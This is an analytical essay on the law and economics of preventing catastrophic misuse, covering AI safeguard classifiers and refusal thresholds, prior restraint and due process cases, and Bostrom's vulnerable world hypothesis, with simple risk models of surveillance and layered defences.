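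The threat of punishment may still deter accomplices, suppliers and anyone who hopes to return to normal life afterwards. Prevention can also deter in a way that punishment cannot, by making success less likely. If blocking cuts the chance of success to one in twenty, an attack that the attacker values at 10 has an expected value of only 0.5, and even a modest risk of prison outweighs that. This deters only attackers who know about the blocking and believe it is effective.

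### Fences, sprinklers and live wires

*The Optimal Structure of Law Enforcement* (Shavell, 1993) classifies methods of enforcement by the type of sanction, when the law intervenes and who takes the action. A later chapter, *Economic Analysis of the General Structure of the Law* (Shavell, 2003), explains when each timing is best. The law can intervene before an act, as when a city fences a reservoir to keep polluters out. It can punish an act whether or not harm follows, as when a court jails someone who shot at a neighbour and missed. It can also penalise the person responsible only after harm occurs.

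Prevention becomes attractive when sanctions work badly, because the authorities seldom identify the culprit or the culprit has too little to lose. Shavell illustrates this with an act that brings a benefit of 50 and has a 10 per cent chance of causing a harm of 1,000. The expected harm is 100, so society would be better off without the act. A penalty imposed only after harm occurs deters only people with at least 500 in assets, because a 10 per cent chance of losing 500 offsets the benefit of 50. A fine for the act itself deters anyone with at least 50. People with less than that will go ahead under either rule, so society has to stop them physically or accept the risk.

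The same reasoning applies to the companies that make AI models. Shavell notes that an accident at a nuclear power plant could cause harm far beyond the owner's assets, so the threat of lawsuits gives the owner too little reason to take care, and governments regulate the plant before anything goes wrong. No AI company could pay for the harm a pandemic would cause either, so liability afterwards would give AI companies too little reason to take precautions, even if victims could prove that a company's model had helped the attacker.

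The case for prevention also depends on its cost. A fence round a reservoir is cheaper than a ring of police officers, but putting an officer in every car to stop bad driving would be, in Shavell's words, "absurdly expensive". Software has changed that comparison, because a safeguard classifier supervises every conversation roughly as Shavell's imaginary officer would have supervised every car.

Shavell's remaining condition is much less favourable to blocking. The less the state knows about which acts are dangerous, the later it should intervene. If it cannot tell who will draw a gun and threaten someone, it may do better to punish people who brandish guns than to stop everyone from carrying them. Safety regulators therefore stick to matters they can judge with some confidence, so they require hotels to install sprinklers but seldom say how much wood a hotel may keep in the basement. Most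 questions about viruses are also hard to judge, because a company that sees only the question rarely knows what the user will do with the answer.

So two of Shavell's conditions favour blocking a possible step towards a pandemic weapon, but ignorance about the user counts against blocking it. How much ignorance is tolerable depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do.

### How much suspicion justifies a block

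Suppose a classifier flags a request. Let q be the probability that the request is part of a catastrophic attack which an answer would allow and a refusal would stop. Let H be the harm from the attack, and B the value that a lawful user loses when the model refuses. Answering then costs qH on average, and refusing costs (1 − q)B. Refusing is the better choice when

qH > (1 − q)B, or, after rearranging, q > B/(B + H).

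If an answer is worth $1,000 to a lawful user (B) and an attack causes $1 billion in harm (H), refusing is justified once the chance that the user is an attacker exceeds about one in a million. At that threshold, nearly a million lawful users lose an answer for every attack the refusals stop, and their combined loss of roughly $1 billion equals the harm prevented. A provider can therefore be right to refuse even when it is almost certain that the user is innocent.

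The threshold moves a long way when the figures change, as these invented cases show.

| Response to a flagged request | Loss if the user is innocent | Harm averted if the user is an attacker | Act when the probability exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse to answer | $1,000 | $1 billion | 1 in 1 million |
| Send it to a weaker model that gives a nearly complete answer | $10 | $1 billion | 1 in 100 million |
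| Refuse, though 999 attackers in 1,000 would find the answer elsewhere | $1,000 | $1 million | 1 in 1,000 |
| Refuse, and so hold up a vaccine project | $1 million | $1 billion | 1 in 1,000 |
| Jail the user after refusing to answer | $5 million | $10 million | 1 in 3 |

The case of the weaker model, which resembles Anthropic's arrangement for Fable 5, shows why a soft refusal is worth designing. If a mistaken refusal does less harm, the provider needs less suspicion to act. Providers have little reason to refuse what any textbook contains, because users can easily find it elsewhere.

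The formula is easy to abuse. If H is $10 trillion, the threshold falls to one in ten billion, and a provider could use it to defend refusing questions about yeast. The best protection is an honest estimate of q. If classifiers around the world block ten million lawful requests a year, and only one request in a decade would have led to an attack, then q is about one in a hundred million. The refusals cost $10 billion a year. The harm they avert averages $100 million a year if H is $1 billion, far less than the cost, but $1 trillion a year if H is $10 trillion, far more than the cost. Nobody can estimate the number of serious attackers well enough to settle the matter by arithmetic, but the formula shows which facts are in dispute.

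Stigler noticed that enforcement agencies tend to ignore the costs they impose on the people they regulate. AI companies have a partial safeguard against this, because frustrated customers can leave. But the companies don't bear the losses when their refusals delay research, so they may still set B too low.

Jailing someone requires much stronger evidence than refusing to answer them, because an innocent person loses years of life rather than an answer, and the refusal has already stopped the immediate danger. Jail would then help only if the attacker would otherwise succeed by another route. If the chance of that is one in a hundred, jail averts an expected $10 million of the original $1 billion, and the last row of the table is based on that figure. Even a one-in-three probability of guilt is far too low for a criminal court. William Blackstone, the eighteenth-century English jurist, held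 that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, the same formula gives a threshold of 10/11, or about 91 per cent. Many people would add that a state may not punish someone who is probably innocent, whatever the expected benefit.

A refused request is also poor evidence of guilt. Rich explains that without a barrier, careful people stay well away from anything that might be criminal, but once they know a barrier will stop them from doing harm, they can relax and rely on it. A biology student who trusts the classifier to catch dangerous questions may ask more freely, and an observer couldn't tell this student from someone who wanted a dangerous answer.

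A report to the police is more severe than a refusal but less severe than a prison sentence. An innocent user who is reported loses some privacy and may get a frightening visit, and the report takes up investigators' time. If companies reported everyone they had good reason to refuse, the police could receive a million reports for each real attacker and would probably overlook the one that mattered.

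### Rich's ledger

In the formula, a refusal causes one loss, B, to one user. A government that required every provider to refuse would cause other losses too, and Rich's article has the fullest list of them.

According to Rich, an impossibility structure has three features. The government must be behind it, either directly through a statute or indirectly, for instance by withholding funds from carmakers that leave out a device. It must aim to make the crime practically impossible, not just unwise. And it must apply to everyone, without a court first finding that a particular person is dangerous. An ignition lock required in every new car meets this last condition, but one that a judge orders for a convicted drunk driver does not. A law requiring every AI provider to block help with biological weapons would have all three features.

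Rich puts preventing the crime itself first among the benefits. Society also saves the cost of investigating and trying offenders, and of imprisoning them, which came to just under $24,000 a year per American prisoner when Rich wrote. Offenders' families stay together, police stop fewer innocent people, and prosecutors cannot single out one group. People may even come to see the blocked conduct as something nobody does. Most of these other benefits are large for a common crime such as drunk driving, but hardly anyone attempts mass killing, so nearly all of the benefit of blocking it is the deaths prevented.

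One drawback of blocking an act beforehand is that it reduces people's autonomy. Rich finds no legal right to commit crimes, but many people feel that drivers deserve a "sporting chance" with speed cameras, and some American jurisdictions have banned the cameras. Yet much of the public would accept almost any burden to stop the most serious crimes. Rich also thinks that requiring people to act usually intrudes on them more than preventing them from acting. By that standard, an identity check is more intrusive than a classifier that users never notice, although the classifier monitors far more of their lives.

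Overbreadth is a bigger problem. A device can measure a car's speed, but many crimes depend on what the offender intended, which no device can measure. So the designer has to block some lawful acts, let some crimes through, or do both. Rich asks how often a system blocks lawful conduct and what kind it blocks. A system that stopped people from making an illegal drug might also stop them from making similar poisons that have no legitimate use, and nobody would lose much. AI providers could apply the same test to biology. Lawful users lose very little if a provider refuses to give a recipe for growing a known pathogen in dangerous quantities, but they lose a great deal if it refuses to explain how viruses enter cells.

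These devices also reduce privacy, because much of what they record will be acts just short of an offence that people have good reason to keep private. Companies and governments can combine these records with others. Function creep is another risk, because a speed limiter could easily include a tracker that reports where the car has been. Rich thinks the pressure to add such features is "certain to be intense", so protecting privacy requires strict limits on what anyone may collect and share.

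Rich also points out that some crimes do good, such as speeding to a hospital or breaking an unjust law. The Supreme Court struck down Virginia's ban on interracial marriage only because Mildred and Richard Loving had broken it. The designer can add an override for emergencies, but other people will then misuse it. Public debate may also fade, because a trial lets people see a law at work and argue about it, whereas people may not realise that the government is behind a device that removes an option. This last worry applies strongly to secret filters. A company can answer much of it by telling users when and why it has refused a request, although a very precise explanation would show attackers where the boundary lies.

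Rich warns that no barrier is perfect and that the people who get past it are likely to be the most determined. If the police see offences fall and move officers to other crimes, the most dangerous offenders may escape. This matters more for mass killing than for any traffic offence. Other offenders may switch methods. A would-be attacker whom one chatbot refuses can turn to an open-weight model, a library or a skilled accomplice. A filter is therefore no reason for governments to cut back on investigators.

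### Cheng's defence and Rosenthal's two objections

In *Structural Laws and the Puzzle of Regulating Behavior*, Cheng (2006) argues that legislators rely too much on "fiat", meaning prohibition and punishment. The alternative is "structure", meaning arrangements that make an offence less profitable or more troublesome. Cheng cites income tax as a success. American employers withhold tax from wages, and banks report the interest they pay. Studies by the tax authorities consistently find that people comply far more when tax is withheld or income is reported than when neither happens.

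Cheng also sees structure as a remedy for arbitrary policing and for the disrespect that casual lawbreaking causes, because it leaves the police only a small group of determined offenders to pursue and punish. This is a strong argument for withholding tax, since stopping 99 per cent of tax evasion would be a great success. The argument is much weaker for pandemic weapons, because the determined few are the entire problem, and a measure that stopped only half-hearted bioterrorists might save nobody.

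Rich takes the phrase "impossibility structure" from Cheng but objects to how lightly Cheng treats privacy. According to Rich, Cheng answers privacy concerns by saying that society should think less about individual rights and more about the general welfare. That answer is too quick, because monitoring can reduce welfare as well as infringe rights, for instance if it discourages researchers from doing useful work. Someone has to measure that loss before dismissing it.

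Danny Rosenthal's *Assessing Digital Preemption (and the Future of Law Enforcement?)* (2011) deals with devices and applications that makers program so that people cannot use them to break the law. Makers can retain control even after a sale. Apple, for example, could remove applications from iPhones it had already sold, and in early 2010 it used that power against sexually suggestive ones. Rosenthal regards digital preemption as a stronger form of familiar controls such as steering locks. Rich disagrees, because a steering lock only discourages thieves, while true preemption makes it impossible for them to succeed.

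Rosenthal considers two objections to such devices, that they may apply a law more fully than is desirable (overenforcement) and that the law may stop changing once nobody can break it (stasis). Both matter when a legislature writes a mandate for AI companies. If a statute had listed the forbidden topics, Anthropic would have had to wait for legislators to amend it before narrowing Fable 5's biology classifier. A law that named the outcome to prevent, and required companies to provide regular evidence of their misses and false alarms, would allow them to correct mistakes.

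### Prior restraint and the hydrogen bomb

A prior restraint is a legal bar on speech before it happens. American courts are more reluctant to allow it than punishment afterwards, partly because the public has heard the speech and can judge it by the time of a trial, while a censor may keep it hidden for good. In *Lovell v. City of Griffin* (1938), the Supreme Court struck down a Georgia city's ban on handing out literature without the city manager's permission. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the Court had suggested that the government could stop a newspaper from printing the sailing dates of troopships in wartime. In 1971, the Nixon administration failed to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, because it could not justify the restraint.

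Rich argues that any impossibility structure which catches lawful speech is a true prior restraint. When an ordinary statute is slightly too broad, courts can refuse to apply it to people whose speech the Constitution protects. A filter prevents the speech from taking place, so there is no case in which a court could make that correction. Congress has chosen to punish some dangerous teaching afterwards instead of blocking it. A 1999 federal law makes it a crime to teach someone how to make a weapon of mass destruction with the intent that it be used in a violent federal crime. A prosecutor can try to prove that intent in court, but a filter has to block or allow the teaching before anyone has established the intent.

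In *United States v. Progressive* (1979), an American court came closer than any other has to approving a restraint on weapons knowledge. Howard Morland, a freelance journalist, had worked out the basic design of the hydrogen bomb from interviews, visits to weapons plants and public documents. He wrote an article about it for *The Progressive*, a left-wing magazine in Wisconsin. Morland and the editors wanted to show that official secrecy was stifling debate about nuclear weapons. When the Department of Energy saw the draft, it offered to help rewrite the sensitive passages. The magazine refused, and the government sued under the Atomic Energy Act, which restricts information about nuclear weapons design even when a private citizen has worked it out independently.

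Judge Robert Warren granted a preliminary injunction in March 1979. Warren accepted that the article was probably not a do-it-yourself guide, since building a hydrogen bomb takes a large industrial effort, but thought it might help a medium-sized country build one faster. He weighed the serious infringement of press freedom if he wrongly stopped the article against the risk that wrongly allowing it could lead to "thermonuclear annihilation for us all", after which nobody would have any rights to exercise. He also saw no reason why the public needed the technical details to debate nuclear policy.

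Warren's reasoning follows the blocking threshold. H was so large, and B in his view so modest, that a small probability was enough to justify blocking publication. But Warren underestimated how easily other people could find the same information. While the case was on appeal, a researcher found a government report with similar details on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library, where officials had put it by mistake. In September 1979 a newspaper in Madison published a letter by Charles Hansen, a computer programmer, that described much the same design. The government dropped the case, and *The Progressive* printed the article that November.

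The case is a weak precedent because no appeal court ever ruled on the injunction. The process was also far more careful than any filter could be. Judge Warren read the article at issue and heard experts from both sides, while an automatic filter acts instantly, without any judge hearing from the people it affects. But a filter withholds one answer from one user, who remains free to publish anything already known, whereas Warren's order stopped a magazine from publishing an article.

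### The right to a hearing

The US Constitution also forbids the government to take away a person's liberty or property without due process, which usually means notice and a chance to be heard. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Supreme Court said that courts should decide how much process is due by weighing the private interest at stake, the risk of a mistake and how far extra safeguards would reduce it, and the government's interest, including the cost of those safeguards. It held that officials could stop George Eldridge's disability benefits first and give him a full hearing later. Six years earlier, in *Goldberg v. Kelly*, it had required a hearing before officials cut off welfare, because people on welfare may have nothing else to live on.

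The Mathews test would probably allow officials to use a government-mandated biology filter to block answers first and hear complaints afterwards. The government's interest in preventing a pandemic is immense, and a hearing before every refusal would make a chatbot useless. Losing a single answer may not even count as a loss of liberty or property. A government list that barred a virologist from every AI provider would be more serious, particularly if it ended the virologist's career, and a court might well require a prompt hearing with someone who could reverse the decision.

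Rich, drawing on the legal scholar Danielle Citron, warns that automated systems make such hearings difficult because people often get no proper notice and cannot find out how the decision was made. Rich therefore wants a mandated system to keep a useful record and let people challenge the technology itself. Keeping a record conflicts with privacy. Deleting everything immediately would protect privacy best, but a wrongly blocked researcher would then have no evidence to show a judge. Keeping the records briefly and allowing access only for appeals and audits seems a reasonable compromise.

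### When a company's refusal becomes the government's

The First Amendment and the due process clauses, like the Fourth Amendment, restrain only governments, so they do not normally apply to a private company that refuses a request under its own policy. The company may even argue that the First Amendment protects its choice of what its model will say. A user whom Anthropic or OpenAI refuses can complain, appeal to the company, sue if it has broken a contract or a statute, or try a competitor. Regulating a company does not by itself make these constitutional limits apply to it. In *Jackson v. Metropolitan Edison* (1974), the Supreme Court held that when a heavily regulated electricity company in Pennsylvania cut off a customer without notice or a hearing, the decision was the company's own and not the state's.

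If a statute, rather than a company's own policy, required providers to block certain biological topics, users could challenge it in court. A judge would first have to decide whether free speech protections cover a chatbot's answers or a person's interest in reading them. A law that only required companies to publish a safety plan and follow it would be harder to challenge, because the companies would still choose what to refuse.

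Officials cannot avoid the Constitution by making threats in private. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission sent book distributors lists of titles it considered unfit for young people, and police officers followed up with visits. The commission had no power to ban a book, but the distributors complied, and the Supreme Court treated the scheme as an unconstitutional prior restraint. A similar rule applies to searches. Federal regulations required railways to test some employees for drugs after accidents and encouraged them to test others. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Court held that the Fourth Amendment covered both kinds of test, but upheld both. The Fourth Amendment could likewise apply if a government pressed AI companies to scan every conversation for signs of a weapons project.

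A filtering mandate could survive constitutional review. A narrow rule would have the best chance, one that blocks only detailed help in making weapons that could kill vast numbers of people and gives legitimate researchers quick appeals. The government would also need evidence that the filter keeps attackers from something they could not easily get elsewhere, the point on which the case against *The Progressive* failed.

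## The vulnerable world argument for near-perfect prevention, and its critics

Nick Bostrom's argument for near-perfect prevention starts from uncertainty about what people will invent. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) argues that if some future technology made mass killing easy, a society might survive only by stopping almost everyone who tried it. The paper describes a system for watching everybody on Earth, which some readers have taken for a proposal, but its conclusion is more conditional.

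### The urn of inventions

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than careful policy. People cannot put a ball back, because they cannot un-invent a technology.

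The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. Atomic bombs turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Bostrom imagines that anyone could instead have set off a nuclear explosion by sending a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Szilard could not have kept this secret for long. To persuade other physicists to stop publishing, he would have had to tell them why, and students would eventually have worked it out. Governments could have closed physics departments or confiscated batteries, but some people would have hidden their batteries. Bostrom expects that nihilists, extortionists and people who just wanted to see what would happen would have destroyed many cities.

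The vulnerable world hypothesis generalises this story. It holds that if technology continues to develop, the devastation of civilisation will at some point become extremely likely, unless civilisation leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". Devastation means an event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's people (about 1.2 billion today), or a fall in world GDP of more than half that lasts over a decade. As a share of the population, 15 per cent is more than double the combined toll of the two world wars and the 1918 flu. By comparison, world GDP fell by 15 per cent or less in the Great Depression.

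The default condition has three features. First, states cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for a small group to do something that nearly everyone condemns. Second, the world has no reliable way to make states cooperate when their vital interests conflict. Third, people's motives vary widely, with many acting out of self-interest and a few willing to destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom calls these few the "apocalyptic residual", and they include the attackers whom no punishment can deter.

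### Which vulnerabilities call for policing

Catastrophic misuse of AI belongs to Bostrom's Type 1, in which a technology is so destructive and so easy to use that the apocalyptic residual will very probably devastate civilisation with it. A more destructive technology can fit this type even if it is harder to use. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If the same team could instead make a pathogen that killed billions from a single release, Bostrom thinks civilisation would probably fall within a few years. He points out that al-Qaeda and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo both sought biological and nuclear weapons.

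Other vulnerabilities have less to do with individual attackers. In Type 2a, a few powerful actors have strong reasons to do something devastating, as two nuclear states would if either could disarm the other by striking first. In Type 2b, the slight harms that a great many people do for ordinary reasons add up to devastation, as they would if the climate were several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide. Type 0 is an accident that nobody foresaw, such as a physics experiment that destroys the planet. Police surveillance would do little about most of these, and Bostrom thinks surveillance could as easily worsen conflict between states as reduce it.

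Bostrom considers four ways to stabilise a vulnerable world: restricting technological development, changing people's motives, policing people extremely effectively, and establishing global governance strong enough to make states cooperate. Halting development altogether would mean ending invention almost everywhere, which he regards as a catastrophe in itself, but he favours slowing the most dangerous work and speeding up protective work.

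Bostrom expects changing people's motives to reduce the risk only slightly. Nobody knows in advance how many attackers a particular black ball would take to devastate civilisation, and he treats each power of ten as about equally likely. Halving the apocalyptic residual cuts the number of potential attackers by only 0.3 of a power of ten. If the uncertainty spans three to six powers of ten, that lowers the risk by 5 to 10 percentage points, in line with the 5 or 10 per cent he suggests.

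More familiar precautions also fail as general solutions. Censorship does not stop people from rediscovering a secret, and controls on materials are useless if the materials are as common as glass. That leaves policing to stop individuals and global governance to make sure every state polices them. Bostrom writes that if one malicious act could start a pandemic that killed billions, it would be unacceptable for any state to go without the necessary controls, even one whose constitution guarantees privacy.

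### The high-tech panopticon

Bostrom illustrates such policing with a "high-tech panopticon", a name recalling Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which a guard could watch any inmate at any time. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" round the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. The tag uploads encrypted video and sound, which software interprets in real time. If the software detects something suspicious, it passes the feed to a "freedom officer" in a monitoring station, who can question the wearer, ask for a better view, or send police or a drone. People may take the tag off only where other sensors can watch them. The system blurs intimate body parts, can hide faces until they are needed for an investigation, and monitors the officers as well. Bostrom chose the Orwellian names to remind readers that a government might use the system for other purposes.

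Bostrom calculates that monitoring everyone would cost less than 1 per cent of world GDP if the price fell to about $140 per person per year. The $140 is an assumption about future prices, and for 8 billion people it comes to about $1.1 trillion a year. The true cost would depend on the software's accuracy as well as the price of cameras, because officers would have to check false alarms. If the software raised one false alarm per person every ten years, officers would have more than two million a day to check. At ten minutes each, that would occupy about 46,000 officers working eight-hour shifts. One false alarm per person per week would occupy about 24 million officers.

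Bostrom thinks the system might save money, because it could nearly eliminate many ordinary crimes and reduce spending on police, courts and prisons. But his argument supports only the capacity to stop acts that a very large majority strongly condemns. The savings would come from using the tags against other crimes as well, which is function creep.

A government without such a system might start locking people up in advance, perhaps anyone who seemed to have more than a 1 per cent chance of trying to destroy a city. Bostrom predicts that after a few cities had been destroyed, the public would probably support jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. That is believable as a forecast, but he also mentions in a note a milder policy that would do less harm to the innocent. The government could keep weak suspects away from the equipment and materials they would need.

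### What Bostrom concludes

Bostrom considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He concludes that it gives a "pro tanto" reason to strengthen preventive policing and global governance, meaning one that other reasons may outweigh. The strength of this reason is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true. He does not judge whether the benefits of these measures outweigh the drawbacks.

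Bostrom himself lists several drawbacks of surveillance and world government. Better surveillance could protect despots from rebellion. An intolerant majority could impose its views on everyone, leaving people with unpopular beliefs nowhere to hide. If people thought everything they said was on the record, they might become guarded and conventional. A world government taken over by a pernicious ideology might end political progress permanently, because no other country would be left to show that people could live differently.

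Bostrom's most troubling argument concerns timing. A surveillance system would take many years to build, but a blogger could publish a recipe for mass destruction with only hours or days of warning. He therefore considers building the system in advance and leaving most of it switched off. He admits that this would create "turnkey totalitarianism", a system of oppression that someone would only have to switch on. Designers could require several independent parties to consent before it ran. He also suggests that starting a careful project in calm times might prevent a more dangerous one in a crisis. This could backfire, since a government that panicked could use the finished system immediately.

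### How close to perfect?

Bostrom wants prevention with "extremely high reliability" but gives no figure. A simple model can supply one. Count an attempt as capable if it would cause a catastrophe unless someone intervened. Suppose that capable attempts arrive at random at a steady average rate of λ a year, and that the authorities stop each one with probability s, independently of the others. Over T years, an average of λT(1 − s) attempts succeed, and the chance that none succeeds is

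e^(−λT(1 − s)).

With one capable attempt a year for a century, λT is 100. If the authorities stop 90 per cent of attempts, ten succeed on average, and the chance of a century without any success is e^(−10), or about 0.005 per cent. That chance rises to 37 per cent if they stop 99 per cent, and to 90 per cent if they stop 99.9 per cent. Preventing nine murders in ten would be an exceptional record for a police force, but the same record against pandemic weapons would almost certainly end in catastrophe within the century. It would still delay the first success, which would come after ten years on average instead of one.

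The answer changes a great deal with the number of attempts, as these chances of a century without a success show.

| Capable attempts, on average | 90% stopped | 99% stopped | 99.9% stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten a year | almost 0 | 0.005% | 37% |
| One a year | 0.005% | 37% | 90% |
| One a decade | 37% | 90% | 99% |
| One a century | 90% | 99% | 99.9% |

Making attempts ten times rarer does as much good as making each one ten times less likely to succeed. The argument for near-perfect prevention also applies only where a single success would be catastrophic. If there were one attempt a year, 90 per cent of attempts were stopped, and each success destroyed one city, about ten cities would be destroyed in a century. That would be horrifying, but still far below Bostrom's threshold.

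In *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, Sotos (2017) uses a similar model to estimate how long such civilisations last. Let E be the number of people or groups able to end civilisation, and P the chance that each of them does so in a given year. The chance of surviving y years is then (1 − P)^(Ey), and the median survival time is about 0.7/(E × P) years. To get a rough idea of how large E could become, Sotos counted the names on papers about genetic techniques from 2008 to 2015 and found more than 1.5 million, about 180,000 of them on five or more papers.

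If all 180,000 could end civilisation, and each had a one-in-ten-million chance of doing so in any year, civilisation's median survival time would be about 39 years. If the chance were one in a billion, it would be about 3,900 years. Nobody has measured that chance. Sotos also accepts that far fewer people are engineering organisms, and an engineer would still have to produce and deliver a weapon. The model is therefore more useful for showing what the risk depends on than for predicting when civilisation would end.

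Sotos mentions an earlier, seemingly more reassuring model by Cooper. In it, each of ten billion people has a one-in-ten-million chance per year of releasing an agent that kills about half the population, and humanity lasts 8,000 years on average before falling below 4,000 people. Those figures imply about a thousand attacks in the first year. Civilisation would collapse long before humanity died out, so the model offers no reassurance about devastation short of extinction.

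Real attempts would probably not be independent or arrive at a steady rate. A success might inspire imitators, and a near miss might frighten governments into better policing. Uncertainty about the rate also affects the estimate. Suppose capable attempts are equally likely to come once a year or once a century, and the authorities stop 90 per cent of them. The chance of a safe century is then about 45 per cent, midway between the two rows of the table. Putting the average of the two rates into the formula would give only 0.6 per cent, which is much too low.

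Several imperfect defences can together stop 99.9 per cent of attempts. Suppose filters on AI models stop 90 per cent, checks on laboratories and suppliers stop 90 per cent of the rest, and vaccines and masks contain 90 per cent of the releases that still happen. Only one attempt in a thousand then succeeds. Layering defences is the most promising way to get near-perfect prevention without a panopticon, but it works this well only if the layers fail independently. If half the attackers who got past the filters were skilled enough to defeat everything else, about 5 per cent of attempts would succeed. At one attempt a year, the chance of a century without a successful attack would fall from 90 per cent to less than 1 per cent.

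### Is there a black ball, and who would use it?

There may be no technology that would destroy civilisation by default, a view that Nielsen (2023) calls the Friendly World Hypothesis in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. On one formulation, people are extremely unlikely ever to attain capabilities that make the end of civilisation nearly inevitable, even with policing and governance as weak as they are now. Nielsen, a physicist, held this view for most of his life but now doubts it.

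Nielsen imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sands of magnesium grains, each with a thin inert coating. Carbon dioxide smothers ordinary fires, so the inhabitants would never have seen one. But magnesium burns hot enough to take oxygen from carbon dioxide, and once the inhabitants understood the chemistry, any of them could start a fire that spread across the planet. Nielsen has checked only the basic chemistry, but the example shows why a long safe history is weak evidence for a friendly world, since the inhabitants' history would look safe until someone made the discovery.

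Even if a black ball exists, very few people would want to use it. Most terrorists have aims such as territory, revenge or publicity, and a pandemic would kill their own supporters. Governments can sometimes negotiate with such terrorists. People who want mass death for its own sake are much rarer, and they may have trouble finding competent accomplices. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to an apocalyptic residual that nothing can deter. That would be over 8,000 people worldwide, but he offers no data for his estimate, and only those with the means to attack would pose a threat.

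Nobody has deliberately started a pandemic that killed a large share of humanity, but this record is only partly reassuring. If the risk of such an attack had been a steady 3.7 per cent a year since 1945, or one attack every 27 years on average, there would still have been about a one-in-twenty chance of getting through 80 years without one. The record therefore rules out very high risks but not alarming ones. It also comes almost entirely from a time when attackers could not ask an AI model for help.

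AI mainly affects E, the number of people who could succeed. Anthropic's warning about Fable 5 and biological weapons is evidence that attackers' lack of skill protects the world less than it used to, at least where safeguards fail. Tests of this kind measure what a model could do for a willing attacker, but they do not show how many willing attackers there are. An attacker with excellent advice would also still have to obtain materials and work undetected. The case that AI is making such attacks easier is therefore stronger than the case for any particular number of attempts a year.

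### Lessig's class on "insanely destructive devices"

Lawrence Lessig, who wrote *Code*, discussed this danger in a 2004 *Wired* column, "Insanely Destructive Devices". The column marked the fourth anniversary of a famous essay in the same magazine by the computer scientist Bill Joy, who feared technologies that could copy themselves. *Using Technology to Deepen Democracy, Using Democracy to Ensure Technology Benefits Us* (2006), a blog commentary, quotes Lessig's comparison of a malevolent virus with an atomic bomb. A bomb is extremely hard to build and its maker ends up with only one, while a virus will become easier to build and could then replicate itself. According to the commentary, Lessig shared Joy's alarm but rejected his technophobic conclusions.

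Lessig and the investor Steve Jurvetson had taught a class on the problem. According to the Foresight Institute's *defending against replicating weapons*, they told their students about an engineered mousepox virus that killed every unvaccinated mouse and 60 per cent of vaccinated ones, and asked how a society should protect itself from poxviruses that kill everyone they infect. The students first suggested more regulation and less freedom. *Lessig on IDDs*, a blogger's summary of the column, reports that Lessig found this reaction "positively soviet". One student then suggested removing people's incentives to make such weapons.

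Reducing grievances would be more useful than Bostrom's pessimism about motives implies. His calculation concerns whether some unknown technology would devastate the world at all, but once prevention is already good, halving the number of attempts helps a great deal. With one attempt a year and 99 per cent stopped, halving the attempts raises the chance of a safe century from 37 to 61 per cent. With only 90 per cent stopped, it raises the chance from 0.005 to about 0.7 per cent, so catastrophe would remain almost certain. Reducing grievances therefore works best alongside strong prevention, and it would not affect attackers who have no grievance.

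### Tyranny as a rival catastrophe

The most serious objection to the panopticon is that it could itself cause a catastrophe. Totalitarian governments killed tens of millions of their own people in the twentieth century, when they had only informers and paper files to track them. A world government with freedom tags would know far more about its people, and its victims would have no other country to flee to. Its rulers could tell themselves that human survival depended on their staying in power, and treat every opponent as a threat to humanity. They might also suppress inventions that threatened their power, including some that would have protected people from attacks, while developing terrible weapons for themselves.

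These are predictions about incentives, and a democratic system with strong safeguards might avoid the worst of them. But the case for surveillance should still account for the risk of tyranny. Suppose surveillance raises the share of attempts stopped from 90 to 99 per cent but adds 10 percentage points to the chance of a lasting world tyranny, and suppose that tyranny would be as bad as a successful attack. If capable attempts come once a decade on average, surveillance raises the chance of a century without a successful attack by about 54 points, far more than it raises the risk of tyranny. If they come once a century, the gain is under 9 points, and surveillance does more harm than good.

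Many people would consider a permanent tyranny worse than a disaster that survivors could recover from, and they should demand more protection from catastrophe in return for universal surveillance. The case for such surveillance therefore depends heavily on how often people would try to cause a catastrophe, which nobody knows. A targeted measure, such as a filter on biology questions, can be justified with much less certainty about how often people would try, because it adds much less to the risk of tyranny.

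Tyranny could also create more attackers. Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, names this possibility after a Chinese astrophysicist in Cixin Liu's novel *The Three-Body Problem*. Ye Wenjie sees Red Guards beat her father to death during the Cultural Revolution, and comes to despise humanity so deeply that she invites aliens to invade Earth. Ćirković proposes that totalitarianism radicalises a significant part of the apocalyptic residual, and that resisting totalitarianism would therefore shrink it.

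The idea is plausible, but its main illustration is fictional, and Ćirković does not estimate the size of the effect. Oppression would have to multiply the number of capable attempts by ten to cancel the benefit of stopping 99 per cent of them instead of 90 per cent. A smaller increase would still reduce that benefit, making an already bad trade-off worse.

### Inventing defences in time

A free society may protect itself by inventing defences. Cheap vaccines, better masks or stronger immune systems could make a pathogen survivable without anyone watching the person who released it. Under Bostrom's definitions, a vulnerability closes once protection becomes affordable, and a weapon is not a black ball if a good defence is ready before it. The dispute is about how often the defence would come too late.

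Some optimists conclude that research should go faster in every field. Suppose a dangerous technology arrives ten years before its remedy, attackers make one capable attempt a year on average, and the authorities stop 90 per cent of attempts. The chance that no attack succeeds before the remedy arrives is 37 per cent. If all research went twice as fast, the gap would shrink to five years and the chance would rise to 61 per cent. This assumes that a remedy exists, that faster research does not also produce more attackers, and that people can deploy the remedy as quickly as scientists invent it.

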